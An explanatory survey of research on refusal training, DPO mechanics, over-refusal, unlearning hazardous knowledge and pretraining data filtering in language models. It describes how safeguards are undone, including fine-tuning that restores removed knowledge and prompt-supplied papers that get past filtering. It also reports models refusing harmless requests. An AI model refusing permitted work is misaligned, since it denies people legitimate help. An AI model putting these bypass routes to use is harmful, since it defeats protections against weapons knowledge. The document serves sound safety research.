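Friedrich and colleagues also ran their prompts through 17 open-weight image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. Newer models tended to produce unsafe pictures more often, with the rate rising about six percentage points a year. The rates for pictures involving hate and self-harm rose fastest, while the rate for nudity stayed flat.

Developers may have become less careful, but the trend has other possible causes. Newer models draw more realistically and follow prompts more closely, which could raise the rate in the same way as fine-tuning did. Size alone probably isn't the reason, since tripling the number of weights made no difference in the controlled experiment. Developers also set different rules, so a company that aims only to prevent illegal images can meet its own standard and still do badly on a test that counts weapons and disasters.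 The flat rate for nudity would fit with developers filtering nudity and leaving most other categories alone, but they would need to disclose more about their training data and safeguards before anyone could check this.

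## Refusal training in chat models: what it changes inside

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it gets, including requests for sexual, violent or dangerous material. Developers therefore fine-tune chat models to decline such requests. Several studies have examined what this training changes inside the models.

### Example refusals and preference pairs

Refusal training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from requests paired with good answers. For a harmful request, the good answer is a refusal. It then moves to preference training, in which each request comes with two answers and the model learns to favour one over the other.

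*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the training recipe for Olmo 3, an open language model, uses 2.1 million examples in the first stage and 150,000 pairs in the second. Most of this data teaches skills other than refusal. One of the safety datasets contributes 10,957 examples and 2,203 pairs.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Olmo 3 after each stage of training. On one set of harmful requests, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 3.0%. Preference training then raised the rate, which was 3.9% after a final round of reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the reduction came from the example refusals used in fine-tuning, though most of the preference pairs were chosen for other purposes.

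The effect of refusal training also depends on who wrote the refusals. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals the model itself wrote when told to refuse. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. Training on its own refusals avoided both problems.

### The DPO objective

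Developers used to do preference training in two steps. They trained a separate reward model on people's choices between answers, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both steps with a single formula, known as DPO:

error = −log σ(β × [log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))])

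P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and P₀ is the probability that a frozen copy, made before preference training, assigns to the same answer.

- The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become.
- The second measures the same for the rejected answer. Because of the minus sign, the error falls as that answer becomes less likely.
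- β sets how strongly the formula holds the model to the frozen copy.
- σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and −log makes the error large when that number is small.

At the start, P equals P₀, so both logarithms are 0 and the error is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes a refusal four times as likely and the harmful answer a quarter as likely, the bracket becomes log 4 − log ¼ = 2.77. With β = 1, the error drops to 0.06, and the pair changes the model little from then on. With β = 0.1, the value used for Index SLM, the error is still 0.56, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities and the model moves further from the frozen copy.

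The formula needs no reward model because the difference in reward between two answers can be calculated from P and P₀. In the older method, the probability that people prefer one answer to another is σ(difference in reward). For the best possible model under a penalty for drifting, an answer's reward equals β × log(P / P₀) plus a term that depends only on the request. Both answers respond to the same request, so this term cancels out of the difference.

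### How GPT-2 learned to avoid toxic words

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined how DPO changes the weights of GPT-2 medium, a small 2019 model with 355 million weights. The training taught the model to avoid insults and obscenities rather than to refuse requests, because GPT-2 medium isn't a chat model.

To find the parts that promote toxic words, they first trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments. It learned a direction in the model's internal values that separated toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They then searched the feed-forward layers, where each neuron has a key k and a value v:

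layer output = Σ f(k · x) v

The vector x holds the model's internal values at that point in the text. The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero, so a neuron adds its value to the output mainly when x points in the direction of its key. Lee and colleagues picked the 128 values closest to the probe's direction and found that the top ones mostly made swearwords, insults and sexual terms more likely. Subtracting one such value while the model wrote lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so these values contributed to toxic text.

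For the DPO training, Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic. On 1,199 prompts chosen to draw out extremely toxic text, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. It became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Yet the weights had barely changed. Every part of the model, including the toxic values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The main change was in x, because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved it away from the keys of the toxic neurons. For example, if k = (1, 1) and x = (2, 1), then k · x = 3 and the neuron activates strongly. An offset of (−3, −1) turns x into (−1, 0), so k · x = −1 and the neuron barely activates, although its key and value haven't changed.

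Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model, which preserves the model's other abilities, also explains why the changes were so small and widely spread. People with open weights can undo this kind of training, and Lee and colleagues did so, bringing the toxicity score back up to 0.458.

### Larger models

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 and three larger models. In each original model, they set selected neurons to their average activity after DPO and measured how much of the improvement this reproduced. They used a different toxicity classifier, so their scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

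| Toxicity score | Original | After DPO | Only 256 toxic neurons changed | Four wider groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Silencing the toxic neurons explains about 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and only 3% in Llama. Most of the effect came from slight shifts in a very large number of neurons. Some neurons that promote toxic words became less active, and some that suppress them became more active. Nearly half of all neurons shifted towards toxicity, but the rest outweighed them. The 2024 account was therefore incomplete even for GPT-2. Its broader conclusion is better supported, since the feed-forward values again barely changed, and Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as thinly masked.

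In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied refusals in three models with eight or nine billion weights each. They trained each model in three ways: on example refusals, on examples with written reasoning about why a request is harmful or safe, and on preference pairs, using a method related to DPO. They then copied internal values between runs on harmful and harmless prompts, and found that the late layers affected refusal most. In nearly every case, though, the first layer already had some effect, which they take as a sign that the models had learned to recognise harm in pretraining.

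In Llama, the training method changed which parts of the model produced refusals. After training on example refusals, a single attention head had the largest effect, while preference training spread the effect over the feed-forward layers. In Gemma, the effect was spread evenly under both methods. Refusal therefore doesn't rely on the same mechanism in every model.

### The first few words of a reply

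Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the token-by-token predictions of chat models and their pretrained versions on harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the pretrained Llama-2, which had no safety training, start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

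The probability of a whole reply shows why this is fragile:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

If the first factor, the chance that a reply begins badly, is 0.001 and the second, the chance that it then continues that way, is 0.9, the product is only 0.0009 and the model looks safe. Ordinary training rarely corrects the second factor. People don't write example answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse, and if a model always opens with a refusal, training never penalises what it would have written after a bad opening.

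As a remedy, Qi and colleagues deliberately wrote such unnatural examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time the answer was a plain refusal, and half the time the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they mixed in harmless requests with its original answers.

| Test | Harmful replies before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens already harmful | 42.1% | 2.8% |
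| First 40 tokens already harmful | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied settings for picking tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

In a test of general usefulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The remedy worked best against the weakness it was designed for and solved much less of the prompt-search problem.

Later work supports the idea of training deeper into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged form of DPO suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100. Models may also detect harm even when their replies don't show it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of this detection grow clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, but appear mainly in the model's internal activations at the marker that opens an assistant's turn, not at the words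 it is writing.

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new data is harmless. Training on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, though Gemma's rate hardly changed. Qi and colleagues kept Llama's rate to 3.2% by penalising changes to the first five tokens of its responses, and the model still learned to summarise almost as well. A company that lets customers fine-tune its hosted model could apply the same penalty.

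### Judging the context

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, so a model can tell a nurse the dose at which a drug becomes dangerous and still decline to help a poisoner. Unlearning that removed the fact would keep it from the nurse too. Retaining the knowledge is a weakness in an open-weight model, because outsiders can retrain it to stop refusing. They normally can't retrain a hosted model, and its operator can add external classifiers to catch harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

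Models don't always judge context well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 responded to a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the question read like an engineering problem and refused when the same question sounded suspicious, because it had been trained to judge the user's apparent intent instead of the danger of the answer.

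For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed what the training rewards:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might get 0.9 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a general answer without the dangerous details 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the model learns to help as far as it safely can. Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in whether they were trained this way or trained to refuse. The first refused less bluntly, and human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the second. The reviewers found the first model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

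More reasoning doesn't by itself improve a model's judgement. Latif and colleagues switched the reasoning mode on and off in four small Qwen3 models without changing their weights. The share of unsafe answers was 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points higher with reasoning on.

### Over-refusal

The main side effect of refusal training is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Nguyen and colleagues measured it with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmful requests, mostly disguised ones, that got a harmful answer. The second is the share of harmless prompts that the model refused.

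| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Example refusals | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| Examples with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| Preference pairs | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Training on plain example refusals gave the worst results in all three models, both for safety and for refusing harmless prompts. The standout was Gemma trained on reasoning examples, which became much safer and refused almost no harmless prompts. Small differences mean little, because the preference pairs came from a different mix of data and the researchers detected refusals of harmless prompts by matching phrases.

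Chat models that refuse more harmless requests aren't necessarily safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones across 21 open-weight chat models. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts, including a request for help with a website about free speech. It also declined to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, apparently because of the topic alone.

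These are mostly small, older models. Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" for its much stronger Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in the areas its usage policy covers.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

Some refusals depend on who is asking. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica for verified adults. Parameter reports that it was to cover only text, with explicit images, audio and video still barred. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely*, OpenAI began estimating users' ages in January 2026, and adults mistaken for minors could correct the error through Persona, an identity-checking company.

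OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's planned adult mode twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment first. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions applied to everyone.

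OpenAI had planned to use the age estimates to offer erotica to adults. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now uses them to move users it identifies as under 18 to a stricter version, which avoids romantic language. Both plans require a model that can vary its answers with the user, so OpenAI could not have offered erotica to adults from a model that had lost the ability to write it.

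## Removing hazardous knowledge from a trained language model

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so anyone who gets around the refusals can still get it. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The developer trains a finished model further so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. Checking whether this has worked is hard, because a model that gives wrong answers may still hold the right ones in its weights.

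### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the research uses a test called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are about biology, 1,987 about cybersecurity and 408 about chemistry. Experts wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that only guesses gets about 25% right.

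A public list of questions about building weapons would be dangerous, so the experts asked about related knowledge, such as an earlier step in the same research or one component of a cyberattack. To check whether these questions work as a proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had left out of the public test as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

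A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

### How RMU works

Along with the test, Li and colleagues published an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It disrupts the model's activations, the values each layer computes for each token, on hazardous text but not on ordinary text. The hazardous text came from the scientific papers behind the biology questions and from hacking-related passages on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. RMU doesn't train on the test questions.

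1. The program keeps a frozen copy of the model and picks one layer, such as layer 7 in Zephyr.
2. It draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout training.
3. It runs hazardous text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the activations at the chosen layer move towards c × u, where c sets the length of the target.
4. It runs ordinary text through both copies and adjusts the weights so that the activations stay as they were.

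The two goals give two error terms:

forget error = average over hazardous tokens of |h − c × u|²

retain error = average over ordinary tokens of |h − h₀|²

total error = forget error + α × retain error

Here h is the activation vector in the edited model, h₀ is the one in the frozen copy, and α sets how strongly the training protects ordinary text. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). If a hazardous token has the activations (1, 2), its forget error is 5² + 6² = 61. If an ordinary token moves from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), its retain error is only 0.01, but multiplying by α, which is 1,200 for Zephyr, adds 12 to the total.

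The direction of u matters little. In an earlier version of the method, Li and colleagues steered the activations towards those of a novice, then found that the effect came from making the activations larger. Later layers have trouble processing such large values. RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues used RMU to try to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from three models. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a test of 57 school and university subjects on which random guessing scores 25%.

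| Model | Hazardous biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Yi's biology score fell from about 50 percentage points above random guessing to 6. Older methods did much worse. LLMU, for example, lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 59.5% while reducing its general knowledge score to 44.7%.

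The model's general knowledge dropped only slightly, but it lost much more in subjects close to the hazardous material. Zephyr's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on ordinary virology, which is no better than guessing, and from 65.0% to 45.0% on computer security. College biology lost only about five points. Wikipedia articles on every subject are too general to indicate which parts of virology to keep. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them, because training on text so close to the hazardous material retaught the model some of it.

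The team didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model. For researchers who need the removed knowledge, the team suggests that a company offer the edited model to the public and the original to approved users.

### How easily the knowledge returns

The first tests of durability were encouraging. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to read the right answers from the edited models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts, which got answers from the unedited Yi in fewer than 50 steps but only gibberish from the edited one after 2,500, though they tried just one question from each subject.

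However, when Li and colleagues fine-tuned an edited model on the hacking texts, its cybersecurity score recovered. They had designed RMU for hosted models, whose operator can apply it after any fine-tuning by customers.

The new training data doesn't have to be about the removed subject. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model edited with RMU. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning mainly obscures knowledge, much as refusal training does.

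Fine-tuning on the hazardous material itself has the same problem as relearning tests on image models: it may teach the model afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way around it. They start from a strict definition of removal, in which the edited weights must carry no trace of what the right answer was:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the answer to a question, θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning method, and I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. For example, if a method had truly removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the edited weights would be the same, apart from random variation, as if the founding year had been 1949.

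Nobody can directly calculate how much knowledge a large model retains after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tune the model on 628 of the facts and test it on another 157. If the model recovers those too, it must still have held them after unlearning.

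recovery rate = edited model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, on facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, and the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three. This figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing already earns some accuracy. If the original model scores 70%, a rate of 88% means a score of about 62%, which keeps roughly four fifths of the original lead over guessing, so most of the knowledge was still there. The removed dates came back even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's general accuracy fell to 25%.

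They also checked that the retraining wasn't teaching the model to guess. They took a model that had never learned a set of invented random birthdays, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. It never scored above 31.2%.

When the researchers first taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, which is close to guessing. Knowledge from fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, and tests that use invented facts may make a method look more durable than it is. Some new methods struggle even with invented facts. *BLADE* (2026), for example, introduces one that unlearned such facts well but did worse when its developers retrained the model on them.

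Deeb and Roger's test can show that knowledge remains but can't prove that it is gone. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some facts wouldn't help with the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

RMU is still a common baseline, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) used it in November 2026. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) applied RMU to models trained on filtered data. An attacker then needed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes an addition to RMU that reduces how much knowledge returns after both harmful and harmless fine-tuning. But according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), researchers still don't understand well why unlearned models relearn so easily.

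### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the removal last by rehearsing the attack, as ResAlign does for image models. Their method, TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary, fragile safeguard and then goes through 750 rounds of training. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps.
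2. It measures how well the attacked version handles hazardous text.
3. It adjusts the weights from before the attack so that a similar attack would achieve less, while keeping the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

total error = λ × error after the attack + error on ordinary text

The number λ, which was 3 or 4 in these experiments, sets how much the first goal counts. Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the result of 64 further steps may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack as shifting each weight by a fixed amount. If the attack moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, and a value lower than 0.53 would reduce the error, the program lowers the starting value of 0.50.

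The results depended heavily on how "error after the attack" was defined. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to predict hazardous text badly, it resisted only the first few steps of an attack, then quickly regained the ability to predict that text. When they instead trained it to be uncertain, spreading its probability evenly over the possible next tokens, the simulated attacks failed from start to finish.

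They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives average WMDP scores.

| | Unprotected model | RMU, before attacks | RMU, after | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

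RMU's protection almost disappeared, while TAR's scores stayed fairly close to guessing. TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with about one point for RMU. TAR was also less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

Average results across attacks also overstate the strength of such a defence, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against attacks that used small adapters, such as LoRA, or some learning rates not included in its training.

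*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined such claims in several case studies and advised against relying too heavily on these safeguards in their current state. It also recommended that researchers limit their claims to precisely defined attacks they have tested rigorously. By that standard, TAR's results support a claim of resistance to several hundred steps of particular kinds of fine-tuning, but don't show that an open-weight model can withstand a determined attacker with more time.

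### Distilling the edited model into a fresh one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a new model instead of keeping the old weights. In distillation, one model, the student, learns to reproduce another model's predictions. Companies already use it to make smaller models that cost less to run. Lee and colleagues first unlearned the unwanted material in one model, then distilled that model into a student that started from random weights.

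They tested this on small models they had trained themselves, so they knew exactly what each had learned. One had learned English and Korean, and they removed the Korean. Another had learned arithmetic, and they removed multiplication and division. When they retrained the edited models on the removed material, the knowledge returned quickly. The distilled students relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never learned the material.

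How well the student model performs is limited by the teacher it learns from. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the operations meant to be removed. Training the teacher to be uncertain about unwanted material gave better results, 80% and 1.3%, and the student trained from that teacher was also more resistant to relearning.

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a compromise called UNDO, which damages the edited model only partly and then repairs it by distillation:

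damaged weight = (1 − α) × edited weight + α × β × noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an edited weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.2 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. A higher α erases more of the old weights, so the model resists relearning better but needs more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas perfect filtering requires checking all of it. For a developer who has already trained the model, the 60 to 80% is in addition to the computation used for the original training, unless the developer was going to distil the model anyway.

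Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO with other unlearning methods under 40 and 500 steps of retraining. Simple methods that had seemed effective before retraining deteriorated quickly. Two methods designed to resist relearning also lost much of their effect under the stronger attacks, while UNDO remained effective at every attack strength tested.

The results on WMDP were less impressive. With Google's Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the return of biology and cybersecurity knowledge in every configuration, but general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original training set. They did not test whether a full-scale run would do as well as the smaller models did.

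### Same outputs, different weights

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why editing a model's outputs isn't enough. They trained one model on English alone, as an example of perfect removal. They then took a model that had learned both English and Korean and trained it to copy the first model's predictions on text in both languages. They measured the remaining difference with a standard formula:

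difference = Σ P × log(P / Q)

P is the probability that the English-only model gives to a possible next token, and Q is the probability that the copy gives to the same token. If P is 0.5 for each of two tokens and Q is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other, the difference is about 0.51. It is 0 when the predictions are identical. In the experiment the difference fell almost to 0, so testing the outputs would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

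Yet when Lee and colleagues retrained both models on Korean, the one that had once learned Korean learned it much faster. A student model trained from random weights to copy the same predictions learned Korean at about the same pace as the English-only model. The arithmetic models behaved the same way. The outputs matched in every case, so the advantage must have come from what remained in the old weights.

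Training a model to imitate ignorance better therefore won't make an edit last if the old weights remain in place. The imitation may still be enough for a hosted model, since safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, as Deeb and Roger accept.

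## Keeping knowledge out during training: Deep Ignorance and DETER

If a developer filters hazardous text out before pretraining, the model's weights never hold the hazardous knowledge, except for what the filter missed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a model resists retraining. They removed documents on the hazardous biology that WMDP covers from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

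Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a mix richer in scientific papers and worked questions, the kind developers often use to finish pretraining. One run took about five days on 128 processors.

### The filter and its cost

The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the main collection, go straight into the training set.
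2. A small classifier reads the rest and estimates the probability that each is hazardous. The program drops a document if any part of it scores above about 1%.

A language model compiled the list of terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier is meant to keep some of these harmless documents in the training data. In the final training mix, the list alone removed 9.4% of documents, and the two stages together removed 5.0%.

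Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Generating artificial examples for the classifier took about half of that. The first stage only looks up words, so it needs almost no computation.

### What the filtered models knew

Someone can get 46% of WMDP's multiple-choice questions right by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that never shows the model the options side by side. Instead, a program computes the probability the model assigns to each answer and picks the most probable one. Random guessing scores about 25% on both tests.

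| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List of terms alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On multiple choice, they kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, so either they retained some of the filtered knowledge or they were still good at spotting plausible answers. General ability hardly changed, with small differences in both directions.

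O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored badly only because the filter had removed examples of biology quizzes. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 other multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two percentage points on hazardous biology, so the gap between them did not change.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

For comparison, the team protected an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining. It trains small LoRA adapters to make the model's internal values on hazardous text perpendicular to their original values, while keeping those on harmless text the same. If a hazardous token originally produced the values (3, 4), the adapters might change them to (4, −3). A second version also disturbs the internal values during training in ways that bring out the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to withstand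 these disturbances.

Before any retraining, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, doing slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the answer options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted for the whole run, which they estimated was more than ten times the resistance of the post-training methods.

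The contrast was even clearer when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. As with RMU, the knowledge must still have been in the weights of the model protected by circuit breaking.

The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data is the more likely obstacle, because an attacker would need experts to collect truly dangerous material. They don't know how much of it an attacker would need.

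### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if somebody provides it. The team had another language model write 1,000 questions, based on abstracts of biology papers, that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could therefore recover much of what the filter removed, although a person who can find the right paper may not need the model to read it.

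Circuit breaking did protect against this, because it disrupts how the model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. Combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection. Models with both defences resisted questions that came with the abstract, prompts that contained 16 solved examples, and attacks on their internal activations. But every defence, including the combination, failed when the team fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstract.

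For a hosted model, this weakness can be useful. A company could train one filtered model and let only approved users connect it to a database of the missing research.

The team also had a language model rewrite the removed papers with wrong facts, then mixed these false versions into the last phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

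Filtering also seems to work better for some content than for others. In other studies, removing toxic text sometimes made safety-trained models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which need no special knowledge. Friedrich and colleagues found a similar difference in image generators, where filtering reduced nudity but not hate.

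### Filtering single tokens

Dropping whole documents discards harmless text and misses hazardous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they tried to remove it while keeping biology intact in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. A document filter classed 18% of their documents as medical, but about half the tokens in those documents weren't medical. Only about 23% of all their documents contained no medical tokens.

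They tried two versions. In masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training ignores how well it predicts them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees the token. Removal is more thorough but leaves gaps in the sentences.

The researchers compared methods by estimating what fraction of the filtered model's computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, the fraction was about one thirtieth with document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth with token removal. Both fractions were smaller for larger models, so filtering was more effective in them. The token-filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions, but lost only a little accuracy in biology and none in other subjects. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking gave bullying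 and social media as causes.

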